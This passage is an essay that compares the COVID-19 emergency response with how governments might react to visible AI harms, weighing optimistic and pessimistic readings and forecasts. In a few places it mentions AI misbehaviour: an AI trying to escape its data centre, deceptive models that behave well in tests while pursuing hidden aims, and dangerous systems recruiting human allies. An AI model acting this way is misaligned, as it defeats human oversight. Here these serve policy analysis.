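# What the COVID-19 Emergency Response Suggests About How Societies Would React to Visible AI Harms

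## What the comparison between COVID-19 and AI claims

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease that doctors in Wuhan, China, first noticed in December 2019. It reached more than a hundred countries within three months. For most of January and February 2020, governments did little, although the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, was publishing case counts and telling its members to get ready. By mid-April, the same governments had ordered or urged more than half of the world's people to stay at home, a measure few of them had prepared for.

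People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence draw different lessons from the COVID-19 response. Some, like Sammy Martin in 2020, look at April and expect that people who planned badly for AI will still react strongly, though late, once its dangers are plain. Others are more pessimistic because of the slow start in February or what happened in the years after the pandemic. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, took this view in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). In early 2021, Soares had advised people worried about AI to practice by pushing governments towards sensible policy on biological risks. By late 2022, he thought the effort had achieved next to nothing. Governments still funded gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Soares argued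 that if a pandemic could not get that research banned, nobody should count on a warning to bring about coordination on AI, where the financial incentives against it are far larger.

The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) also made the comparison for a general audience in *Something big is happening in AI*, asking readers to think back to February 2020 and suggesting that AI was now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. He wrote about jobs, advised readers to save money and learn the tools, and said little about what governments might do. Soares was writing about what governments learn after an emergency, rather than how strongly they react during it. Some of the disagreement over COVID-19 comes from conflating the two.

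### From Wuhan to the end of the emergency

Two good chronologies cover the opening months of the pandemic. One is the day-by-day log that WHO (2020) kept of its own response, and the other is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested. Medical Xpress' *Coronavirus* (2020) reports the news agency AFP's count of people under confinement.

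| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission reports 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. WHO learns of them the same day. |
| 11 January 2020 | The genetic sequence of the new virus becomes public. |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China. |
| 20 January | Chinese health experts say on national television that the virus passes from person to person. |
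| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown, as the reported count reaches 830 cases and 25 deaths. |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency. There are 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, at 118,000 cases in 114 countries. |
| 18 March | 500 million people are under some form of confinement. |
| 25 March | The figure reaches 3 billion. |
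| 17 April | It passes 4.5 billion, about 58% of the world's population, in 110 countries and territories. |
| 5 May 2023 | WHO ends the emergency. |

WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January, the strongest alert it could issue, but it could have done so a week earlier. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly, in part because the rules allowed only two choices, emergency or no emergency, and several members thought there was too little information to justify an emergency. On 4 February, with only 176 cases outside China, the Director-General told member states that they had "a window of opportunity".

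Most governments missed the chance to act in February 2020, which the Independent Panel calls "a lost month". The Panel gives two reasons: governments underrated the threat and did not know how to respond to it, and waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the severity was uncertain. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic, uses the same phrase about February in the inquiry's second report, *Module 2 Report* (2025). She adds that all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case, in which the virus would infect up to 80% of the population.

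By March the virus had spread to many more countries. According to the Panel, a strikingly large number took concerted action only after it was spreading locally or nearby, or when their hospitals were beginning to fill. WHO had also started to use the word "pandemic", which is not defined in the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which it declares international emergencies. It is hard to say whether the word or the filling hospitals did more to make governments act, because both came at about the same time. A minority of countries had acted earlier. Several were in East and South-East Asia, where the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a related disease, had led governments to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak.

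Governments did confine billions of people, but AFP's April count of 4.5 billion includes people who were only advised to stay at home. About 2.93 billion were ordered to stay at home, though most could still go out to work, buy necessities or see a doctor. Another 1.03 billion, in countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada, had official advice without compulsion, and some 500 million lived under evening and night curfews.

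Countries reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. That is certainly too low, because many people died without being tested. Statisticians also estimate excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes above what past trends would predict. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts it at 22.1 million for the same four years, about three times the reported number. This estimate includes people who were never infected but died because the health system could not treat them for something else. It remains uncertain, and the policy institute Chatham House cites a range of 19.2 to 36.3 million.

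The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, almost half the total. By then, most of the lockdowns of spring 2020 were long over and vaccination had begun. Governments therefore took their broadest emergency action well before most of the deaths occurred. When WHO (2023) ended the emergency, it cited falling deaths and hospital admissions and high levels of immunity, after health services had given 13.3 billion vaccine doses. It also asked governments to keep up their preparations to avoid "a cycle of panic and neglect".

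### The terms of the comparison

The comparison applies only if AI develops slowly enough for people to react. In a slow takeoff, AI becomes transformative over years, with visible effects along the way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined it economically in 2018 as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a sufficiently fast takeoff, AI could go from unremarkable to overwhelming in days or weeks, and even the quickest governments of 2020 would have been too slow. The virus spread over months, which is faster than a slow takeoff, so the long period before the pandemic may be the closer match. That period is a discouraging precedent, because the summary of the Independent Panel's report describes years of pandemic warnings that governments did not act on.

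A warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future risk plain without itself being a global catastrophe. SARS was one for the countries it hit hardest. Soares treats COVID-19 as a warning of worse pandemics to come, but it fits the term awkwardly because its roughly 22 million excess deaths make it a catastrophe in its own right. *Will there be warning shots?*, the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is hard to predict whether AI will produce any warning shots and that society is unprepared to make full use of one. *Warning Shots* (2026) argues that governments don't need a warning shot, because job losses, for instance, could create the political will to stop AI without any system going out of control.

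The broader term "visible AI harm" covers any damage or near miss that an AI system causes and that the public and governments can see and trace to AI. Tracing a harm to AI may be harder than seeing it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. Everyone would notice the disease, but its connection to AI could stay in doubt for years, as the origin of COVID-19 has. People might react very strongly to the disease without reacting to AI at all.

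In epidemiology, the reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects, and R0 is its value before anyone reacts. An epidemic grows while R is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. If R is 3, 100 cases lead to 300 in the next round of infection and 24,300 in the fifth. If R is 0.7, the same 100 cases fall to about 17 by the fifth round. How strongly a country needs to react therefore depends on the virus. If people halve their contacts and R halves too, an R0 of 1.8 falls to 0.9 and the epidemic dies out, but an R0 of 3 falls only to 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing. AI has no agreed equivalent of R, so governments have no single figure for judging whether their measures are enough.

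The reaction lag is the time between the first credible warning and the first measure strong enough to matter. Both dates are debatable. Measured to its first lockdown on 23 March 2020, Britain's lag was 83 days from the Wuhan bulletin or 53 days from WHO's declaration. Wuhan locked down 23 days after the bulletin. Because infections multiply, a short delay late in the period can lead to many more deaths. Hallett cites evidence that locking down one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

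### Seven premises

In its hopeful version, the inference from the pandemic to AI runs as follows.

1. A danger becomes visible.
2. States react strongly. They take drastic action, meaning measures that impose large, immediate costs on most people or on a whole industry, such as a lockdown or a halt to AI training.
3. They react in time, before the danger has grown beyond what their measures can contain.
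4. They act together. They agree on measures and carry them out jointly, which is more than each adopting something similar alone.
5. The effort lasts as long as the danger does.
6. Society can bear the cost.
7. AI resembles a pandemic in the ways that matter.

Therefore, if AI systems begin to do visible harm, states will bring the danger under control.

The first six premises are general claims about how societies deal with danger, and the events of 2020 are evidence for or against each. The seventh is that the result also applies to AI. Any one premise can be false while the others are true, and this seems to have happened during the pandemic. In February 2020 the danger was public knowledge, but most states did not react. In March Britain reacted strongly but, according to Hallett, too late. Chatham House describes the worldwide effort as improvisation by separate states, from voluntary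 measures in Sweden to strict quarantine in China, with no international mechanism that worked. Hallett accepts that the lockdowns saved lives but also blames them for lasting damage to the economy and to people's mental health. Later sections test the premises against fuller evidence.

An argument with seven premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. As an illustration, if each premise had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all seven hold would be about 48% (0.9⁷). At 80% each, it would be about 21%. The premises also depend on each other, since a state that acts early can often manage with milder restrictions. Hallett thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, Britain might conceivably have avoided a mandatory lockdown.

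Some predictions depend on only part of the list. For governments to do something drastic about AI, the danger must be visible, the reaction must be strong and the likeness to a pandemic must hold. The prediction that drastic action will avert a disaster depends on everything else on the list as well. Someone who expects a large reaction can therefore agree with Soares that it would not save anyone. Soares's complaint about pathogen research is also compatible with a large reaction, since the American government funded that research in 2022, two years after much of the United States had gone into lockdown.

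### How far one pandemic can be evidence

Before the AI incidents of 2026, there was little direct evidence of how governments respond to visible AI harm, which is partly why the debate has relied so heavily on an analogy with a single event. In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 was just one example, since a government can be competent at one task and hopeless at an easier one. Other readers named cases in which governments had acted forcefully, including the Y2K computer bug and asteroid tracking. The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a more encouraging precedent than the pandemic, because states did pass lasting reforms after it. Chatham House, which compares the two, attributes the difference to existing institutions, a well-understood cause and losses that fell on all the major economies at once.

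Governments also watched each other, so the 110 countries and territories are not 110 separate tests. Some of what they did was policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one state to another by imitation, pressure or learning. The number of people under confinement rose sixfold in the week after 18 March. Imitation cannot explain all of that rise, because the virus was reaching many countries at the same time. But to the extent that it does, the world's response reflects a few early decisions that many other governments copied. If the first European governments to lock down had chosen otherwise, the evidence might look quite different.

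The threats themselves also differ. People have long experience of epidemics and need no theory to fear one. A virus earns nobody any money, whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it, as Soares stresses. Yet some differences favour the optimist. Lockdowns required billions of people to change how they lived, while Shumer reckons that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI. Halting their work would require much less of the public than the spring of 2020 did, but a good deal more of the companies.

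## The optimistic reading, that people react late but strongly

The hopeful case comes from Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI. X-risks, or existential risks, could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Martin called the outbreak partly a rehearsal for facing such a risk on 27 February 2020, when forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of the virus spreading to billions of people at 19%. By June he had concluded that Western governments had planned as badly as he and his friends expected, and had been slow to commit to any strategy or respond to new evidence. But he also concluded that once the danger was close, these governments and their citizens reacted much more strongly than he had thought they would.

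Martin named this strong late reaction the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to", after a joke in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero*. As Martin defines it, people and their governments reliably recoil from imminent danger, more strongly than many observers had expected, but the reaction fades once the danger is no longer imminent. He grants that nobody expected people to walk calmly to their deaths, so the claim is about the size of the reaction. He also says the claim is about errors in forecasts rather than about the world itself, so it gives no further reason for optimism to someone who already expects governments to react strongly to AI.

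### The forecasts that failed

The economist Robin Hanson wrote on 19 March 2020 that people shouldn't have high hopes if their government "merely copies a few surface features of China policy". Martin takes Hanson to mean that most governments would fail to suppress the virus unless they went as far as China, by forcibly isolating the sick and welding people into their flats. Two months later, New Zealand, Germany and many other countries had suppressed their first waves with only some of China's measures. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.4 in Wuhan. The milder measures worked less well, but any R below 1 was enough to suppress the virus.

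Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong member, predicted on 1 March that 190 to 760 million people would die. The range comes from multiplying a few rough estimates. If half of the world's 7.6 billion people caught the virus, there would be 3.8 billion infections. Early reports suggested that 10 to 20% of infected people needed hospital care, and with hospitals overwhelmed, perhaps half or all of those patients would die. WHO's later estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths is about a ninth of the low end of that range.

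British officials made a different mistake by underestimating how well people would comply. According to Martin, behavioural scientists advising the government were nearly certain that people would not follow a strict lockdown closely enough, and this helped to delay it. Compliance was then "higher than expected". Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry agrees that people complied, and its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* gives some of the credit to the "Stay At Home" campaign.

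Martin may have blamed the wrong people, though. A related idea, "behavioural fatigue", was that the public would tire of long restrictions. The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* reports that Robert West, a member of the government's behavioural science committee, denied that the idea came from the committee. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had promoted it, and Nation.Cymru quotes Hallett's finding that it has "no grounding in behavioural science". Whoever was responsible, people in charge of the response underrated the public.

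Martin adds smaller examples. Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, but it did not. Tara Kirk Sell, a public health researcher, said in a podcast that she had doubted that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States until they happened. Wei Dai became less pessimistic after reading a blog post arguing that any modern population would accept draconian measures before letting its health care collapse.

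### How fear can hold R near 1

Martin attributes what happened next to fear acting as a control system, like a thermostat. When cases rise, people read about it and stay at home, or their government orders them to. Each infected person then meets fewer others, so R drops below 1 and cases fall. After a while people relax and go out again, R climbs back above 1, and the cycle starts over.

The blogger Scott Alexander had noticed that R had stayed strangely close to 1 in the United States and worldwide for a month or two. If people had cut their contacts by some fixed amount, R could just as easily have settled at 0.6 or 1.7. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that when R lands almost exactly on its tipping point, "the right reaction is suspicion". Martin agreed that it was no coincidence.

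Suppose, for example, that R0 is 3 in an imaginary city, and people there decide how careful to be based on the number of cases in the last round of infection. Below 2,000 cases, they keep half of their usual contacts, which makes R 1.5. Above 2,000, they keep only a quarter, which makes it 0.75. If the city starts with 1,000 cases, the next eight rounds have 1,500, 2,250, 1,688, 2,531, 1,898, 2,848, 2,136 and 1,602. R is never exactly 1, but it averages about 1.01 from the second round to the ninth.

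The threshold of 2,000 is arbitrary, but it strongly affects how many people are infected. If people became frightened only at 20,000 cases, R would still average about 1, but the city would have roughly ten times as many infections. A control system can therefore prevent runaway growth and still allow a great many deaths if the public tolerates a lot of illness before changing its behaviour.

The cycle also changes as people become immune. With an R0 of 4 and no caution, three quarters of the population must be immune before R falls to 1. If mild caution already holds R at 1.5, one third is enough, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. This is why Martin expected the United States to end up with what he called partial herd immunity, after a long period in which hospitals struggled to cope.

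He also thought that frightened people change their behavior even without government planning, since foot traffic fell before lockdowns began and in places that never had one, and that planning adds to this effect. If the default is an R of 1, modest extra measures can make a large difference. Lowering R to 0.9 would reduce 1,000 cases to about 350 after ten rounds of infection, instead of leaving them at 1,000.

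Five weeks after publishing the essay, Martin reported that R in the United States had moved above and below 1 in what looked like a full cycle. The record is short, and a graph cannot show how much of the movement came from fear, official rules or the weather. But his explanation predicts this pattern, and a fixed reduction in contacts would not easily produce it.

A control system like this needs a threat that develops over months and people who know roughly how bad things currently are. Martin suspects that COVID-19 may have been the first disaster on this scale to meet both conditions. Even now, nobody knows exactly where or when the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Martin expected high-trust societies to do better because their members can more easily agree on how dangerous the situation is.

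People can also only react so strongly, and a virus with a high enough R0 would spread anyway. Martin argues that if R0 had been between 1.5 and 2, the measures taken in the United States and elsewhere "would have worked perfectly", even though governments had not been taking the threat seriously three weeks before. If R0 had been 8, they would clearly have failed. The table uses his figures for the 2020 reactions to check this roughly. It assumes that the real R0 was 3, the lower end of his range of 3 to 4, and that each reaction would block the same share of transmission for any virus.

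| Reaction in 2020 | R achieved | Share of transmission left | R if R0 were 1.5 | R if R0 were 2 | R if R0 were 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, loosely coordinated | 1.0 | 33% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| European lockdowns | 0.7 | 23% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Wuhan lockdown | 0.4 | 13% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Even the American reaction would have quickly ended an epidemic of the milder virus. Against the worse one, Wuhan's lockdown would have kept infections roughly level, and any weaker response would have failed. The people and governments are the same in both cases. Martin's optimism therefore depends on how bad the threat is, which nobody chooses and people may not know until it has arrived.

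### The later waves and the final toll

Martin was writing after the first wave, and in Britain the later waves mostly followed the same pattern. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that in autumn 2020 the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast brought in restrictions too late and made them too weak or too short. England could have had a brief "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October, but waited until 5 November and then needed a longer one. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it had to do more, and its two-week "firebreak" began on 23 October. When the more transmissible Alpha variant spread at the end of the year, all four UK governments waited until infection levels were critical and then locked down again.

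This supports both halves of Martin's claim. Planning was still poor, although everyone could now learn from the spring, and the strong reaction still came when hospitals were in danger. Scotland was an exception that autumn, when it introduced strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown at that stage. Another exception came in spring 2021, when the Delta variant appeared and all four governments delayed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated first.

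Omicron, which arrived in late 2021, spread much more easily than earlier variants and came closer to Martin's virus with an R0 of 8. More than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022, despite vaccination. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concludes that the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as its predecessors or the vaccines less effective. Britain avoided that outcome mainly because the virus was milder and scientists had already developed effective vaccines. Fear played a smaller part that winter than it had in 2020.

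Forecasts of the worldwide death toll are harder to score. Martin noted that forecasts from Metaculus and the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, were consistently below 10 million deaths, and he thought the main reason was the strong late reaction. The 7.0 million reported deaths fit those forecasts, but the 22.1 million excess deaths are more than double the 10 million figure, and almost half of them came in 2021, after most of the lockdowns. Martin had said that the reaction would not last without an imminent threat, but he said less about how many people would die as it strengthened and faded.

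*UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (NDTV, 2025) puts Britain's Covid death toll at more than 235,000 by the end of 2023. That is about 0.35% of the population, while Wei Dai's forecast implied 2.5 to 10% worldwide. Britain reacted late several times, yet the share of its population that died was about a seventh of the forecast's low end.

Part of the difference came from an error in the forecast rather than from the reaction. The early estimate that 10 to 20% of infected people needed hospital care was far too high. Martin later calculated a UK rate of 2.3%, from 131,412 hospital admissions and about 5.75 million infections by 22 July 2020. Using this figure in Wei Dai's calculation, with nothing else changed, reduces the forecast from 190–760 million deaths to about 44–87 million, which is only two to four times the actual excess mortality. The wrong hospitalisation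 rate therefore explains more of the error than all the other factors together, including vaccines, hospitals that mostly kept working, the lockdowns and the fear. This split is rough, because Britain's population is older than the world's, and because the reaction helped to keep hospitals working and to delay infections until there were vaccines.

Martin knew about this problem in June 2020. He replied that the hospitalisation rate has no bearing on predictions of how many people would be infected or which measures governments would adopt. That is a good answer for his best evidence, which is Hanson's forecast and the British doubts about compliance. It is a weaker answer for Wei Dai's forecast, because the virus probably did go on to infect more than half of the world's population, and the reaction delayed those infections more than it prevented them.

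Some forecasts were too optimistic. Econlib published one early in the pandemic that put American deaths at 99,000, assuming that 6% of the country would be infected and under 0.5% of those would die. The real number was over a million. Martin was collecting predictions that had turned out too gloomy, mostly from people he read, so his list can't show that forecasters generally underestimate human reactions.

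### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert made the general claim that people who predict disasters too often assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse and resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug. Some could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

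Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction describes what the speaker expects to happen. A prediction of disaster may frighten people more than a warning, because they expect somebody to act on a warning, and if it frightens them enough, they will prevent the disaster it predicted.

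Readers replied with cases where people did sleepwalk into disaster. They cited the First World War, which followed a month of diplomacy; the sinking of the *Titanic*, which took over two and a half hours; and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert answered that sleepwalking does happen, but less often than people think. Settling this would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which one reader pointed out would be very hard to assemble. Averted disasters leave little trace, and it is often unclear whether they would have happened.

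The exchange led Schubert to list five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the catastrophe comes too fast for people to react
- it is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to observe
- people can see it, but more immediate concerns crowd it out
- conflict, or the temptation to let others bear the cost, gets in the way
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed

In January and February 2020, the second and third conditions applied to COVID-19 in most countries, but by late March, as hospitals filled, neither did. Schubert's examples of the second condition are the financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

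Schubert later agreed with Martin's essay in a comment, and Martin replied that sleepwalk bias seemed to be the mirror image of his own effect. Schubert could also cite a prediction that an economist friend had made on 9 March 2020, in a discussion of sleepwalk bias. The friend wrote that most rich countries would not see very high mortality, but only because they would take drastic measures. Martin had no such advance prediction, and admitted that he had first said "we were wrong" in April, when much of the evidence was already in.

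Martin also finds support in two arguments that don't depend on the pandemic. In one, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the United States, with over 300 million people, should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about the people living there now. This shows what a rational country would do, but acting in February 2020 was just as much in every country's interest, and few did.

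The other argument concerns nuclear war, which the world has come close to several times. Martin suggests that people tend to step in at the last moment, though he calls the idea speculative. He bases it on a point made by Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk. Sandberg observed that if humanity had survived only by luck, the record should contain very few near misses from the years when the arsenals were largest, because a near miss then would usually have ended in a war that left no one to record it, but the record looks roughly the opposite.

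### Barnett and the inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and future of AI, applied similar reasoning to regulation in November 2023. He objected to what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity in many stories about AI risk. In one of them, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people, an AI system tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets both as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert had replied to that story that people understand oil spills and would be much more alarmed by harm from a new technology that was getting more powerful every year.

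Barnett thought 2023 had proved Schubert right. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to become stricter as the systems improved, because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI would advance noticeably over years, and because people naturally care about not being killed.

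To make this testable, Barnett gave a probability of 60 to 90% that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model might behave well in tests while pursuing other aims. Regulators could require developers to test models in simulations, question them after altering their internal workings, have a second model check their answers for lies, or search inside them for hidden motives. He did not say any of these would be foolproof.

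Barnett was more worried about bad rules than about having none. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong bipartisan support to stop piracy. The law also banned bypassing digital locks even where nobody was infringing copyright, which critics say discouraged research on cryptography. Barnett feared that politicians would act on AI in a similar hurry, with a poor grasp of the risks, so he preferred careful work by experts to campaigns to alarm the public.

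Barnett and Martin are both optimists, but Barnett expects people to act with foresight, while Martin expects almost no foresight and thinks fear will make people act late. The pandemic is evidence for Martin's view on this point. If Martin is right, Barnett's worry about hasty rules is more serious, because a government that starts late has little time to draft good ones.

Barnett's forecast has eight years to run, but it began badly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the question *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, resolved to "no". In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation and that consensus was hard to reach. However, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic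 Risks* (2026) reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

By early December the proposals had become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate these models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. One would also require a licence before release. The White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. None of the bills is law. An evaluation regime would satisfy Barnett's forecast only if it included real tests for deception.

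Forecasters lean towards Barnett, but how far depends on the wording of the question. In early 2026, Manifold showed an 82% chance that the United States would have rules with mechanisms for uncovering AI deception before 2035. In mid-2026, 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance to a stricter outcome, that the United States will require accredited bodies to check some AI systems for catastrophic risks by the same date. Both figures predate the December bills, so they may now be too low. Barnett's range still looks reasonable, but the bills came three years after his essay and followed a year of AI incidents, which looks more like a late reaction than foresight.

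### Long neglect, then sudden bans

Martin sketches how a slow AI takeoff might follow the course of the pandemic. It lasts a couple of years, and some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. A group of safety people raise the alarm, and most others ignore them. People learn as little from smaller disasters along the way as most governments learned from the earlier coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. News organisations and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes suddenly change for no obvious reason, everyone panics, and governments ban or restrict AI development just before the crisis hits, or possibly when it is already too late.

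Martin's recollection of February 2020 helps explain the sudden change. Even experts who were worried spoke mildly then, because they did not want to cause a panic. Each listener saw calm people all around and concluded that calm was appropriate. Opinion can then turn very quickly once a few people speak frankly, even without new facts. An absence of public alarm about AI this year is therefore weak evidence about how alarmed people will be next year.

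Martin concludes from this that a little forewarning could be worth much more than past performance suggests, because people may waste nearly all the time they have and still do something drastic at the end. He doesn't claim that this would be enough. He says the effect doesn't help with dangers that require people to plan in advance or look beyond immediate incentives, and that it depends on leaders and citizens being able to tell how dangerous things are right now. He adds that it might be weaker for AI than for disease, which people remember and instinctively find disgusting. One reader pointed out that staying at home in 2020 was also the selfish thing to do.

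Another reader asked how slow an AI takeoff would have to be for panic to come in time, and nobody in the discussion had an answer. For a virus, R0 and the strength of the reaction determine whether it does. For AI, it would depend on how close the technology was to being uncontrollable when governments acted, and on how long their measures kept it from getting any closer.

A later comment on Martin's essay is pessimistic about both. The commenter expects that by the time of the panic, developers may need only 10 to 100 times more computing power to reach AI far beyond human ability. A ban on larger training runs would stop them from using that much, but researchers would keep finding more efficient algorithms, and the ban would give them a strong incentive to look. The commenter thinks such a ban would work for several years at most. In 2020 governments also had to hold out for only a limited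 time, and the delay from lockdowns was useful because vaccines arrived. For a late AI ban to help in the same way, an equivalent to vaccines, such as a reliable way to make advanced systems safe, would have to be ready before the ban stopped working.

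## The pessimistic reading and the view that preparation decides

Martin's hope depends on an AI takeoff slow enough for a late panic to do some good. Shortly before his essay appeared, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that slowness might not help much. People expect a slow takeoff to let institutions learn from experience with weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna thought the pandemic had offered the same chances, and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

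### Krakovna's three wasted chances

Governments learned some useful lessons from SARS, but these carried over badly to COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Fever checks, for example, work much better against a disease that people mostly pass on after they fall ill. General AI might differ from earlier, weaker systems in a similar way, in which case the remedies that worked on those systems could fail.

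Most Western governments also ignored the warning signs. Experts had been predicting a coronavirus outbreak for years, and governments could have spent February buying protective equipment and building up testing. Krakovna finds this a bad sign because the precautions were cheap and the risk was widely recognised. The risk from general AI is less tangible and less well understood, so governments may find it even easier to put off preparing for it.

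People were also slow to agree that the problem was serious. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most others agreed, and risked looking hysterical. Krakovna sees the same irony in debates about AI, where dismissing the risk passes for prudent scepticism and wanting early action looks like panic. Each new advance may also stop counting as "real AI" once it is familiar. She suspects that nothing short of general AI arriving will convince everyone that it is time to act.

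After the Omicron wave, Krakovna added more examples. Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew by then that early lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. People took a long time to agree that masks mattered and that the virus was airborne, and in many buildings they were still disinfecting surfaces for little benefit. Like Soares, she noted that the pandemic had not led to a ban on gain-of-function research.

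She also took some hope from the response to Omicron. Governments generally reacted to it faster than to the original virus, so institutions may get better with practice, at least at spotting warnings that resemble earlier ones. Smaller disasters with narrow AI (systems built for a limited range of tasks) might give them that practice.

Krakovna concluded that unless institutions become more competent before general AI arrives, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. Rapid change might replace bad institutions with better ones, or it might just break the existing ones. She called the argument "fairly speculative" and said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

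Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, because the virus had played no part in anyone's life until it suddenly mattered everywhere. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the world's work before the most dangerous period, and people would see its effects as plainly as they see cars. Krakovna granted that only the poor preparation before 2020 resembled a slow takeoff, but she doubted that familiarity would cause alarm. She thought that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would worry more about AI, while others would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

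Krakovna and Martin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All three of her complaints are about foresight, which Martin also thinks was dreadful. He puts his hope in what people do once the danger is close, which she barely addresses. The wasted chances to prepare are harmful either way, but society can survive them only if a late reaction can still contain the danger.

### Will AI risk become a partisan issue?

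Wei Dai, whose forecast of COVID-19 deaths had proved far too gloomy, thought Krakovna was not pessimistic enough. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that dangerous AI systems would easily find human "allies" who would help prevent an effective response. He thought competent institutions would then require deep reform of democratic politics, which he considered unlikely because so many people already worry about political dysfunction that they would have found any easy fix by now. The later forum essay *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* also predicts that misinformation about AI will spread as soon as the technology affects everyday politics.

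American behaviour in the pandemic gives Dai some support. Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, reviewed research on the United States. At first, members of both parties largely approved of the health agencies' handling of the pandemic. Approval then fell, especially among Republicans, who also became less likely to follow public health advice. Party politics came to correlate with poor health. The review does not settle whether the public turned against the response first, or some political leaders first lost interest in it and took their supporters with them.

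The pattern is less clear outside the United States. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories and found no significant link between infection rates and either how democratic a country was or whether its elected head of government had run a populist campaign. This is only weak evidence against Dai, because populism is a rough stand-in for partisan division, but it suggests that the American experience was not typical.

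In America, partisan division over COVID-19 grew after the first strong measures, so it was a greater threat to sustaining the response than to starting it. AI might divide people earlier, because many people earn money from it or like using it, and would have reason to oppose restrictions from the start.

### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah summarised Krakovna's post in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research. He agreed that the response to COVID-19 was worse than it could have been, but gave three reasons to expect a better response to AI.

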